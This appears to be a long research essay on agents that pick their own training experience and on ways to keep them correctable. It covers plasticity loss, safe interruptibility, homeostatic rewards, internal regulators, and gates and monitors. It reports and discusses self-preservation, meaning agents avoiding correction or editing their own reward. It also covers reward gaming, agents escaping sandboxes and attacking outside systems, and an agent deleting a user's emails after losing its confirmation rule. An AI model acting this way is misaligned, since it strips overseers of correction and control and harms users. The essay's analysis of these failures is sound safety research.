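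If the agent seeks learning progress, the result depends on how it measures that progress. Suppose the robot succeeded with knives 90% of the time by the old standard and never succeeds by the new one. Signed progress falls to −0.9, so the robot avoids knives just when it needs the practice. Absolute progress rises to 0.9, so the robot practices with knives, but only briefly. If it compares its last 20 attempts with the 20 before them, both sets are all failures after 40 attempts under the new standard, so progress is zero with 460 episodes still to go.

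The learnability reward p(1 − p) has a similar gap. It is zero both when the solver always succeeds and when it always fails, so a task stays near zero reward if a correction turns reliable success into reliable failure. Under Absolute Zero's formula, a task earns the proposer about 0.07 on average if the solver gives the corrected answer in 1% of attempts, and 0.65 if it does so in 25%. Self-selection therefore slows the start of a correction, but can speed it up once it is partly working.

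These figures are calculated from the selection rules, and real agents may not follow such rules exactly. Developers can also insert the 500 cases themselves if they know which cases the agent needs. The agent would then learn partly from data it didn't choose. The passive Atari agents described earlier learned poorly from such data unless they also generated some of their own.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

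The estimate of 500 examples assumes that the robot's network still learns as well as it did when it was new. Researchers call a decline in this ability "loss of plasticity." *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes it from forgetting because a network that loses plasticity becomes unable to learn new information, whether or not it keeps the old.

The decline is well documented. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks trained by standard methods on a continuing series of problems gradually got worse at learning, until they did no better than a network with few layers. This happened on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and in reinforcement learning, across many variations of network and algorithm. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement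 Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), agents cycled through a sequence of Atari games and lost the ability to learn good policies. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) extends the experiments to agents that learn only from experience gathered with their current policy.

The cause is less settled. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a network's parameters in whichever direction reduces the error. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, by Prakash, He and colleagues, reports that at the start of a new task, before the network fails to learn it, the error surface loses its meaningful directions of curvature, which makes gradient descent ineffective.

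Engineers can counteract the decline in plasticity. Dohare and colleagues kept networks plastic indefinitely with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the less-used units to random values. They conclude that gradient descent needs a random component to sustain learning, and they take the method's success as evidence that the problem isn't inherent in neural networks. For an agent under correction, though, a reset might erase something it has learned correctly, such as the right way to hold a knife, if the units that encode it are rarely active.

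Language models also lose plasticity, at least when they are small. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* tested models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. The smaller models lost plasticity earlier, and the loss occurred even when the mix of languages in the training data stayed the same. Absolute Zero's models were roughly 10 to 45 times larger than the largest of these, so they might lose plasticity later, or too little to matter.

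These experiments don't isolate the effect of letting an agent choose its tasks. An agent that moves on whenever it masters something keeps changing its own training data, which could worsen the loss of plasticity. If that loss doubled the number of knife examples the robot needed, and only 0.1% of its episodes involved knives, it would need a million episodes. A short period of safety training barely helped one of the self-trained models that Shao and colleagues studied. Loss of plasticity might explain this, but the training may simply have been too short. Researchers could test for loss of plasticity by teaching the model something unfamiliar before and after self-play and comparing how many examples it needs.

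### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

People can also interrupt an agent while it is acting, but the interruption becomes part of the agent's experience. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its reward was correct and its owner wanted the boxes brought in. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias.

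Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s).

Here π is the agent's usual policy and π_INT is the interruption policy, which might make the agent step back from a cliff. I(s) is the probability that the situation s calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often the interruption takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its usual policy still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without them.

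Whether an agent meets this standard depends on how it learns. Two common algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the future reward after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

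If someone forces the agent to stop in a state, Q-learning still calculates that state's value from the best action available there, so the interruption doesn't lower the value of going there. Sarsa uses the forced action instead, so a Sarsa agent learns to avoid states where people interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong show the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with an example that uses a discount factor of 0.5. A safe option earns 0.9 at every step, for a total value of 1.8. A better option earns 1 each step, for a total of 2, but it passes through a state where people interrupt the agent at least half the time and make it take an action that earns nothing. These interruptions reduce the better option's value to at most 1.75, so Sarsa settles on the safe one. Q-learning still values the better option at 2. A small change is enough to fix Sarsa, which is to compute the target with an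 action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the forced action, whenever someone interrupts the agent.

The proofs for these two algorithms require a finite world in which the agent can reach every state from every other. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. A stop button that always worked could prevent this, so the button has to fail sometimes. In one schedule that meets the proofs' conditions, the button fails with probability c/log t at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, it fails about 14% of the time at step 1,000 and 7% at step 1,000,000. A smaller c makes failures rarer, but the agent takes longer to learn about situations in which people usually stop it.

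Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an ideal agent in any deterministic computable world, but that agent keeps exploring at random, which carries the dangers described in the previous section. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be made safely interruptible as easily. Language models such as Absolute Zero's are trained with policy-search methods.

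A safely interruptible agent doesn't learn from being stopped. If someone stops such a robot every time it reaches for a blade, it will still reach for the blade again. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the task reward is already correct. When it isn't, people have to change the reward as well as stopping the agent.

### When an interruption is novel

Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. A novelty bonus makes seeking them more likely. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside, but half its trips outside end in a shutdown. If each shutdown earns a bonus x, a trip is worth (1 + x)/2 on average, which beats sorting when x is above 0.2. If the nth shutdown earns 1/√n, the robot prefers going out until the 25th shutdown, when the two options are equal, and afterwards it prefers to stay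 in. With a bonus above 1, a shutdown would earn more than carrying a box, so the robot would have a reason to go out in the rain.

The bonus may not fade if it rewards prediction errors, because people don't react exactly the same way each time. A robot that can make someone rush over by approaching the stairs is like the maze agent that could change the television channel. A reward for learning progress would be less vulnerable to this problem, since progress stops once the robot has learned all it can about the person's reactions.

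Q-learning offers some protection if the interruption only forces the agent's actions. The agent may learn that those actions lead somewhere novel and repeat them later, but it doesn't value a state more highly because someone might take control there. This protection disappears if a person physically carries the robot, because Q-learning then treats the person as part of the environment. These predictions follow from the update rules. Researchers could test them by training otherwise identical agents with and without a novelty bonus and counting how often each provokes an interruption.

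### Avoiding experiences that would change the agent

A more capable agent might foresee how a training experience would change it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines a person who presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a bin. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so the AI comes to pursue tidy rooms rather than the button. If the AI later realizes that pressing the button would train it to press the button again, it can foresee that it would stop putting trash away, so it leaves the button alone. Turner compares this to people who avoid addictive drugs.

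Turner uses the argument to explain why agents are unlikely to take control of their own reward, but the same reasoning could lead an agent to avoid correction. If an agent pursues tidy rooms and foresees that a round of training would make it pursue something else, it has a reason to avoid that training. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's suggestion that the AI would probably want control of its reward button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. An agent that selects its own experience could avoid such changes without touching the button, by practising something else.

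Turner's argument and the proofs of safe interruptibility apply to different agents. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover agents that try every action in every state. Turner replies that a real agent that explored this way would quickly kill itself, so theorems that rely on such exploration don't describe the agents people will build.

Others dispute how widely the argument applies. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the agent's target. An agent that plans by predicting its future reward might press the button because it expects more reward afterwards. Turner later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world. This limit weakens the argument's application to correction, which requires the agent to predict the effects of its own training,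 because such methods don't directly train it to do so. A large network might still learn to make these predictions, especially if it started as a language model. Turner says he had not yet analysed that case.

The argument also gives little protection early in training, before the agent can foresee anything. An agent with a novelty bonus might press an unfamiliar button to see what happens, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model the consequences. By the same logic, correction should be easiest early on. According to *Two notions of a goal*, an agent with a training cut-off chooses actions only after deployment, while a continual learner learns as it acts. A continual learner would have to keep avoiding correction, but it would also keep having opportunities to influence its own training.

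Turner supports the argument with reasoning and comparisons to people, so it remains a conjecture that agents would avoid some experiences to preserve their values. Avoidance alone wouldn't confirm it, because a robot that loses reward for touching blades may stay away from knives without foreseeing any change in itself. Researchers could offer an agent two equally rewarding rooms and tell it that they will train it only on what happens in one of them. If the agent avoided that room, and still avoided the training room after they switched which one it was, foresight would be a more plausible explanation. A language model could also escape a correction by never trying the behaviour its trainers want to reinforce.

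### Can human feedback keep the reward on course?

Silver and Sutton propose letting user feedback keep adjusting the mixture of signals that an agent maximises. This plan relies on the agent remaining open to correction. They suggest that a neural network could compute the reward, so a small amount of feedback could guide a large amount of autonomous learning. They also expect that such an agent could recognise when it is causing concern or distress and change its behaviour.

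In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful agents will learn mainly from experience but argues that this plan would not make them safe. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, a powerful agent could pressure or manipulate the user into giving good ratings. Adjusting the mixture of reward signals doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous, even if the system can choose among 100 signals.

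Byrnes also argues that feedback can come too late. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans with a value function, a learned estimate of future reward, and corrects this estimate only after it has acted. That correction is little help if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward. Like Turner, he points to people who refuse addictive drugs. He describes people with alcoholism who take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, as changing their own reward to match their values. An agent might similarly change its reward to protect goals that its developers wanted to correct.

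At present, developers train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change something and try again. Byrnes accepts that this works and will keep working for a while, but he expects it to fail once an agent can anticipate the intervention and plan around it, perhaps by hiding its intentions. Early failures might give little warning, because developers would train away the visible symptoms and assume they had solved the problem. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he adds that open-ended autonomous learning will bring further severe alignment problems.

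Silver and Byrnes agree on more than Byrnes's tone suggests. In a podcast Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe will take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes thinks that a suitable reward function probably exists but that nobody has found one. They disagree mainly about whether feedback can correct a bad reward before the agent learns to get around the correction.

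Silver and Sutton's answer is reasonable for a fitness assistant that miscounts steps, because the user can notice the mistake and the reward can change. Byrnes's prediction of catastrophe depends on an agent that can deceive or overpower people, and he supports it with arguments and analogies to humans rather than experiments. His examples show how an agent could exploit particular rewards, but don't prove that every combination of rewards is dangerous. He largely exempts today's language models, which he thinks get most of their behaviour from imitating human text, although he sees more troubling behaviour as reinforcement learning plays a larger part.

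Even if the agent cooperates, later correction depends on what the user sees. If the agent does something objectionable in 0.1% of episodes and the user reviews a random 1% of all episodes, the user will see the problem about once in 100,000 episodes. A reward network might generalise well enough to need only a few objections, but the agent must still encounter similar situations again before the new reward can change its behaviour in them.

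## Regulation inside the agent

A person who reviews 1% of an agent's episodes can't supervise most of its learning, but a regulator inside the agent could act at every step. The fullest proposal for one comes from Dupoux and colleagues, whose System M would replace the engineers who now run each stage of training. They call their proposal a "blueprint" that needs substantial further work, and they report no implementation.

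### How System M would work

System M would manage three other parts. System A learns by observing, for example by predicting what comes next in a video. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. An episodic memory stores experiences for later use. System M receives a few summary signals and uses them to connect and disconnect the other parts, but it doesn't process images or motor commands itself.

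The signals are of three kinds:

- Epistemic signals describe the state of the agent's knowledge, such as its prediction error, confidence or learning progress.
- Species-specific signals come from built-in detectors for important things in the surroundings, such as a face or an object approaching fast.
- Somatic signals come from the body, such as its energy level or damage to it.

System M can respond by opening or closing a data path, switching a part of the agent between learning and ordinary use, giving that part a target or an internal reward, or replaying memories. If the robot in the kitchen makes a large prediction error about a drawer, System M might send the camera images to System A for learning while System B pulls the handle. When the battery runs low, System M might disconnect the motors and replay the day's attempts while the robot charges.

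A fixed table determines which response follows which signals. Systems A and B keep changing throughout the agent's life, but System M does not. An outer loop, modelled on evolution, sets the table in advance:

1. A set of numbers φ, which plays the part of genes, determines the starting systems A₀ and B₀ and the controller M.
2. The agent goes through a simulated life, in which Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment).
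3. A fitness function, written by the developers, scores the whole life.
4. The outer loop adjusts φ to improve the score and starts again.

Each simulated life provides only one data point, so Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of lives. If each took an hour of computing, a million run one after another would take 114 years. System M also needs well-calibrated signals from Systems A and B, which in turn learn properly only if System M guides them well. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting in simple environments and gradually making them more varied and unpredictable, so that the three systems can develop together.

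Parts of the design already exist separately. Some agents more often replay experiences they predicted poorly, and others switch between planning and quick reactions depending on the task's difficulty. Nobody has combined these parts into one controller.

### Regulation in animals

Dupoux and colleagues base the design on animals, whose internal signals can change what they notice, how fast they learn and how they act.

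| Signal | Effect in animals |
|---|---|
| Pain | Interrupts current plans, triggers a quick reaction and can teach a lesson from a single event |
| Hunger | Increases exploration and makes food easier to notice |
| Uncertainty | Leads the animal to decline a choice it would otherwise make |
| Mild stress | Encourages exploration and mental simulation |
| Severe stress | Shifts the animal to quick reactions and familiar rewards |

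Sleep separates learning from acting. The brain blocks incoming signals from the senses and outgoing signals to the muscles, while memory and learning stay active, so an animal can rehearse a jump without the risk of falling. A robot that learned this way would also avoid accidents during rehearsal, but it could still learn the wrong thing. If a faulty sensor had recorded that a drawer never moves, replaying the record would only strengthen the error.

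Critical periods limit when certain kinds of learning can happen easily. At six months, infants can distinguish individual monkey faces as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost much of their ability to tell monkeys apart. A similar limit in an agent would protect established skills from drift, but it would also make mistakes learned during the critical period harder to correct, such as a robot's habit of holding knives by the blade.

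The built-in detectors are often very simple. Infants, for instance, prefer faces because they prefer a dark T shape on a light background. An outer loop could easily discover a detector like this, but objects other than faces could easily trigger it.

Addiction shows how such signals can fail, since a drug can produce the signal without the benefit that usually comes with it. A formula helps show when this keeps satiation from working as it should, which is to stop an animal from consuming too much.

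### Rewards with a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as a reduction in need. The body has an internal state H, such as its glucose level, and a set point H*, the ideal level. The drive D measures how far apart they are. With squared distance,

D(H) = (H* − H)² and rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁).

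Suppose the set point is 10 and each meal adds 5. A meal that takes the animal from 0 to 5 gives a reward of 100 − 25 = 75. The next meal, from 5 to 10, gives a reward of 25. A third meal overshoots to 15 and gives a reward of −25. A bonus of 5 per meal with no satiation point would reward the third meal, and even the hundredth, as much as the first.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) compared the two kinds of reward in a small grid game where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One version of the agent received a fixed bonus each time certain events occurred, such as picking up the key. In all 20 runs it kept repeating these events, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. Another version had three needs that grew over time, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Under the same training settings, none of its 40 runs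 ended in this kind of repetition.

Satiation didn't always stop the agent from repeatedly dropping and picking up the key. The agent did this in 18 of 20 runs when the learning algorithm rescaled its training signal and the needs grew quickly. The agents gained nothing from this habit. When the needs grew even faster, agents with the habit finished with a negative total homeostatic reward because they relieved one need while the other two went unmet.

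Keramati and Gutkin's reward also depends on discounting. Suppose an agent at its set point of 10 falls to 0 and then returns. It loses 100 and gains 100, so without discounting the detour costs nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the gain counts for only 90 and the detour costs 10. The reward can be rewritten to show why:

D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁) = [D(Hₜ) − γD(Hₜ₊₁)] − (1 − γ)D(Hₜ₊₁).

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The rest is a penalty for being away from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with any discounting, the policy that maximizes reward also minimizes discounted deviations from the set point.

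With several needs, their general formula is

D(H) = (Σ |H*ᵢ − Hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

Squared distance corresponds to n = 2 and m = 1, which makes the needs independent. Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1, so that a strong need reduces the reward for satisfying others. With n = 4 and m = 2, the first meal still earns 75 if food is the only need. If thirst is also 10 units from its set point, the same meal earns about 38. A designer could use this effect to make curiosity less rewarding while a more urgent need is unmet.

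The theory also suggests how an agent might avoid deadly states without visiting them. In a simulation, an agent could move its internal state up or down by one unit at a time. It moved at random at first, so it was unlikely to go far in one direction before turning back. When it returned to a state, it had already learned that moving further out from there was punishing. Starting 30 units from the set point, it never went more than 40 units away in a million moves. This works when danger lies many small steps away and every step makes the agent's condition noticeably worse. It would not help a robot at the top of the stairs, whose condition doesn't worsen before it falls. Recovery may also get harder as the agent deteriorates. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) treats this as the defining feature of a vulnerable body.

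Satiation fails when the agent misjudges what it has consumed. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate the effect of food from its taste, before digestion. Suppose an animal at 0 tastes saccharine, which has no calories, and estimates that it adds 5. The animal receives a reward of 75, but its true state stays at 0, so the next taste brings another 75. Unless the animal corrects its estimate, a reward that should have run out after two meals continues indefinitely. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that, in their model, seeking reward is equivalent to staying healthy only if such estimates are unbiased.

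### Language models with targets to maintain

The safety argument for bounded goals is that an agent that wants only a certain amount of something has less reason to take extreme action to get more. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) presents grid-world tests designed around such goals, including tasks with several objectives and several agents.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) applied the idea to language models. In some tasks, a model had to keep one or more quantities near a target over many steps, and its reward was lower when a quantity was too high or too low. In others, it had to balance objectives with diminishing returns. After each action, the model received the new readings and a reward as text.

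The models often began well and then failed in systematic ways, long before their context windows were full. Some stopped balancing their objectives and increased a single one without limit. A language model can therefore follow a clearly bounded goal for a while and then act as if the goal had no bound. The models received rewards only as text, so the tests don't show whether training on those rewards would have prevented this.

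### Are the uncertainty signals calibrated?

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the cases where it estimates an 80% chance of success. System M would use such estimates to decide when the agent should practise. Suppose it ends practice once estimated success reaches 90%. If the estimate is too low, the agent practises longer than necessary, but the extra attempts help correct the estimate. If the agent estimates 90% but succeeds only 70% of the time, it stops practising and gathers no evidence of the mistake. Estimates of noise cause similar trouble because they are least reliable in unfamiliar places.

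Conway-Smith (2026) writes in *Metacognitive Skill Learning* that AI is widely thought to still lack metacognition, the capacity to monitor and control one's own thinking, and that engineers must build it in explicitly. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites earlier research in which leading language models misjudged their own competence in more than a fifth of cases. Kale and Dhami tried to improve this self-knowledge in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, without using outside labels during training.

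In their method, the model writes tasks that it believes it can or can't do. It then judges each task eight times, and its reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. For example, if six of eight answers say "feasible", the reward is 0.75. Kale and Dhami measured the results in two ways:

| Model | Agreement with its own earlier judgements, before and after | Score on outside questions, before and after |
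|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 33.6% → 43.0% | 56.1 → 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.2% → 48.3% | 62.2 → 68.3 |

The outside questions matter more, because a model that gives the same wrong judgement all eight times still earns the full reward. These questions, half of them answerable, came from a published set, and both models improved on them. But the scores remain modest. The measure, F1, combines how many cases of a given type a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. If the researchers calculated it for one type, as is common, a model that put every question in that type would score 66.7. Progress also nearly stopped after about 25 rounds.

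The models also found ways to exploit the reward, which was meant to measure self-knowledge, by choosing what to ask themselves. Kale and Dhami noticed that the models were writing tasks that were too simple or too complicated, with wording that made agreement easy. For example, a text-only model will readily agree that it can't generate an image. The researchers had to filter out near-duplicates, badly formed text and tasks with telltale words.

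### Can the agent manipulate its own signals?

Metoyer tested the most direct form of manipulation by adding an action that instantly reset all three of the agent's needs. Agents solved the key-and-door game in 71 of 80 runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second game, adding the action reduced the number of successful runs from 20 of 20 to none.

Satiation limited what the agents could gain by pressing reset. Each need started at 0.5, so the starting drive was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and an agent could collect no more relief than that in an episode, however often it pressed. An agent that reset its needs once or twice and also completed the task could earn at least 1.46. Solving the game therefore earned more than pressing reset alone, but the agents still failed to learn how to solve it.

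These agents' choices remained close to random, and in some settings they pressed reset less often than an agent choosing uniformly among its seven actions, so it would be misleading to call them addicted. Once they had reset their needs, picking up the key or opening the door brought little further relief, so they lost the small rewards that had led other agents towards the goal. That loss can't fully explain why they rarely solved the game, because agents that received only the task reward solved it in 11 of 20 runs, against 1 of 20 for agents with the resettable needs on the same starting seeds.

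Charging the agent for each press restored the task:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the game, of 20 | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer wrongly predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too small to help, and reports this along with the other failed predictions. The remedy was easy to apply because the designer knew which action interfered with the signal. In a kitchen, many ordinary actions could interfere with it. For example, a robot that needs to see clean surfaces could turn its camera towards a white wall instead of wiping them.

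### Does a learned regulator become another proxy?

Developers can train a regulator instead of writing its rules by hand. Spens, Burgess and Behrens (2025), in *Modelling the Control of Offline Processing with Reinforcement Learning*, built one that manages an agent's learning during artificial sleep. In one task, the system has to recognise ten kinds of clothing. Each cycle works as follows:

1. While awake, the system stores 200 new images.
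2. During sleep, the controller chooses three learning steps in a row. At each step it can train the classifier on stored images, train an image generator on them, or train the classifier on images from the generator.
3. The system wakes and takes a test. The controller's reward is the classifier's accuracy on all ten kinds of clothing.

The stored images are the best training material when each waking period includes every kind of clothing. If a period includes only two kinds, training on its images makes the classifier forget the others, so the generator's images work better because they are more varied, even though they are lower in quality.

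| How the system chose what to learn from | Accuracy with two kinds per waking period | Accuracy with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 30.7% | 41.1% |
| Stored images only | 17.1% | 41.1% |
| Generated images only | 30.7% | 35.5% |

The controller matched the better fixed strategy in both settings without being told which to use. In a maze that kept changing, it learned to update a model of the maze and then practise inside that model. The agent reached its goal in 82% of attempts, compared with 16% when it only replayed stored attempts. A separate component learned which images to practise on, favouring typical examples at first and unusual ones later.

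These tasks are small, and the method for valuing examples takes a lot of computing. In the image task, the method also needs labelled examples to measure progress, which an agent on its own may not have.

The controller learned to protect old knowledge because the test covered all ten kinds of clothing. If the test had covered only the two kinds the system had just seen, training on stored images would probably have scored well, and nothing would have trained the controller to prevent forgetting. A learned regulator is therefore trained to improve only what its designers test. If a kitchen robot's waking test measures only how many drawers it opens, the regulator may neglect memories of near-accidents, because replaying them takes time and earns no reward. Agent57's controller and the outer loop that would produce System M have the same limitation. Agent57's controller, for example, evaluates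 its settings by game points alone.

### Can a fixed regulator handle the unforeseen?

Dupoux and colleagues avoid some of these problems by fixing System M during the agent's life. A regulator that doesn't learn can't drift, and the agent can't train it to prefer easier tests. Developers could also examine a fixed table once instead of after every update.

They admit that a hardwired controller may seem extreme, since people acquire new learning strategies at school. They reply that a fixed controller can support flexible learning if it handles a few general operations. For example, it might always direct attention to someone who is pointing or speaking in a commanding tone, and leave Systems A and B to learn from whatever that person teaches.

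This is plausible for new content but less so for new dangers. Suppose a robot has built-in detectors for heat, impact and heights. A gas leak triggers none of them, so System M receives no alarm. If the gas affects something the robot can sense, its prediction errors may rise, but the table might treat high prediction error as a reason to investigate. The robot would then stay in the room because it is following a rule that works well with unfamiliar drawers.

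More varied simulated lives would cover more cases but would take more computing. Developers can also train a regulator and then freeze it, as Spens and colleagues did with their controller when they evaluated it. Freezing prevents further drift, but any gaps left by the training remain. Their experiments covered only the settings in which the controller had trained, so they don't show how a frozen controller would perform in a new setting.

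### Why good regulation doesn't guarantee good goals

An excellent regulator makes an agent's learning efficient and stable, whatever the learning is for. If a burglar owned a robot that had calibrated confidence, couldn't tamper with its own readings, and rested at sensible times, the robot would learn to open locks quickly and with few accidents.

Homeostatic reward has a built-in but narrow purpose. Keramati and Gutkin's proof concerns only the agent's own internal state. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* explores linking an agent's needs to those of a partner, which could give the agent a reason to help. Designers would still have to decide whose needs count and where to put the set points. A set point also limits how much of something the agent seeks, but not how the agent gets it. For example, a robot with a set point for the cleanliness of the kitchen floor might still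 lock the children out to keep the floor that clean.

Dupoux and colleagues place responsibility for goals in the outer loop, where developers design the fitness function and the simulated environments. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Like Ecoffet and colleagues, it distinguishes what training rewards from what the trained system pursues. It warns that a trained system that searches for good plans itself may not inherit the safety properties of the process that produced it.

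Suppose the outer loop rewards robots for tidy kitchens, and one robot comes to pursue tidiness while another comes to pursue empty counters. If everything in the simulated kitchens belongs in a cupboard, both robots earn the same score, and no fitness score can distinguish them. In a real kitchen, the second robot would put away medicine that someone had left on the counter to take that evening, and a better regulator would only help it do so sooner.

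## Gates around the agent and tests before deployment

A gate outside a robot might stop it from clearing away someone's evening medicine. A regulator won't, because tidying the counter serves the robot's goal. Developers can place gates before the agent acts, before the record of an action enters its training data, before an update to its network becomes permanent, and before a new version reaches users.

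Suppose the kitchen robot spends its free hour at night looking for whatever it is worst at predicting, and chooses a bottle of drain cleaner with a child-proof cap. That choice can pass through all four gates.

### May the agent take the action?

A program between the robot's policy and its motors can check each planned movement against a list of permitted objects and forces, and block any that involve the bottle. In unclear cases, it can wait for a person to decide. Language-model agents need a similar check on their tool use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

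A monitor that only raises an alarm gives less protection. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. An agent that takes one action per second could take 3,600 actions in that hour. OpenAI has since built a faster off switch, which stops research workloads within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. An agent could still do harm in that time, for example by spilling drain cleaner.

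This gate fails if the agent finds a route that the rules don't cover, as the OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot did. It also fails if the only copy of a rule is in the agent's memory. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that had been told to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

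False information about the environment can cause trouble too. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they broke into were real. It now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

### A limit on expected cost

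Designers can also build a limit into the learning itself. In constrained exploration, the agent receives a cost cₜ at each step as well as a reward rₜ. The cost might be 1 for every object it breaks. The agent looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where d is the highest expected cost the designers accept. The reward can include a novelty bonus, so the agent can explore freely within the limit.

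A common method puts a price μ on cost. The agent maximises reward minus μ times cost, and after each round the system adjusts the price:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(measured cost − d)),

where η controls how fast the price changes.

The limit applies to an average, so it can allow rare disasters. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 0.1 per night allows one broken glass every ten nights, or one flood counted as 100 broken glasses every thousand nights. Designers can set a separate limit for floods if they anticipate them.

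The limit may also hold only after the agent has learned. Suppose careless practice breaks 1.1 objects a night, careful practice breaks none, and each breakage adds 1 unit of novelty. The robot stays careless until μ reaches 1. If μ starts at 0 and η is 0.05, μ rises by 0.05 a night and reaches 1 after 20 nights. By then the robot has broken 22 objects, as many as the limit allows in 220 nights. After that, each careless night raises μ by 0.05 and each careful night lowers it by 0.005, so the robot is careless about one night in eleven. It then meets the limit of 0.1 breakages a night on average but exceeds it on every careless night.

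Other methods restrict the agent from its first step. One that Sheth and colleagues list keeps exploration close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. This works best when damage gives some warning. Suppose the robot may squeeze 10% harder than its hardest safe grip so far, starting from 5 newtons. A bottle that bursts at 12 newtons without creaking first will burst on the tenth increase. The agent could also learn only from recorded data. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, note that this removes the physical risks of exploring, but that the agent may behave unpredictably when its surroundings differ from the recordings.

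Developers need to count violations throughout training to know whether such limits work, since an agent that ends up safe may have done a lot of damage while learning. Qi and colleagues recommend measuring how often an agent violates its constraints as well as whether it succeeds. Anthropic has published related but less direct training figures, which count flawed training environments rather than violations per step.

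### May the record enter training?

Suppose drain cleaner was missing from the list of forbidden objects, and the robot opened the bottle by crushing the cap. The record shows a success, so training on it would encourage the robot to crush more caps. Before the record is used for training, a human or automated reviewer needs to check that the robot earned its reward in the intended way, that its sensors worked and that the task had a legitimate solution.

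Anthropic reports that environments where a model can cheat, or must cheat to succeed, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

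By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. Some flawed environments still stayed in training too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

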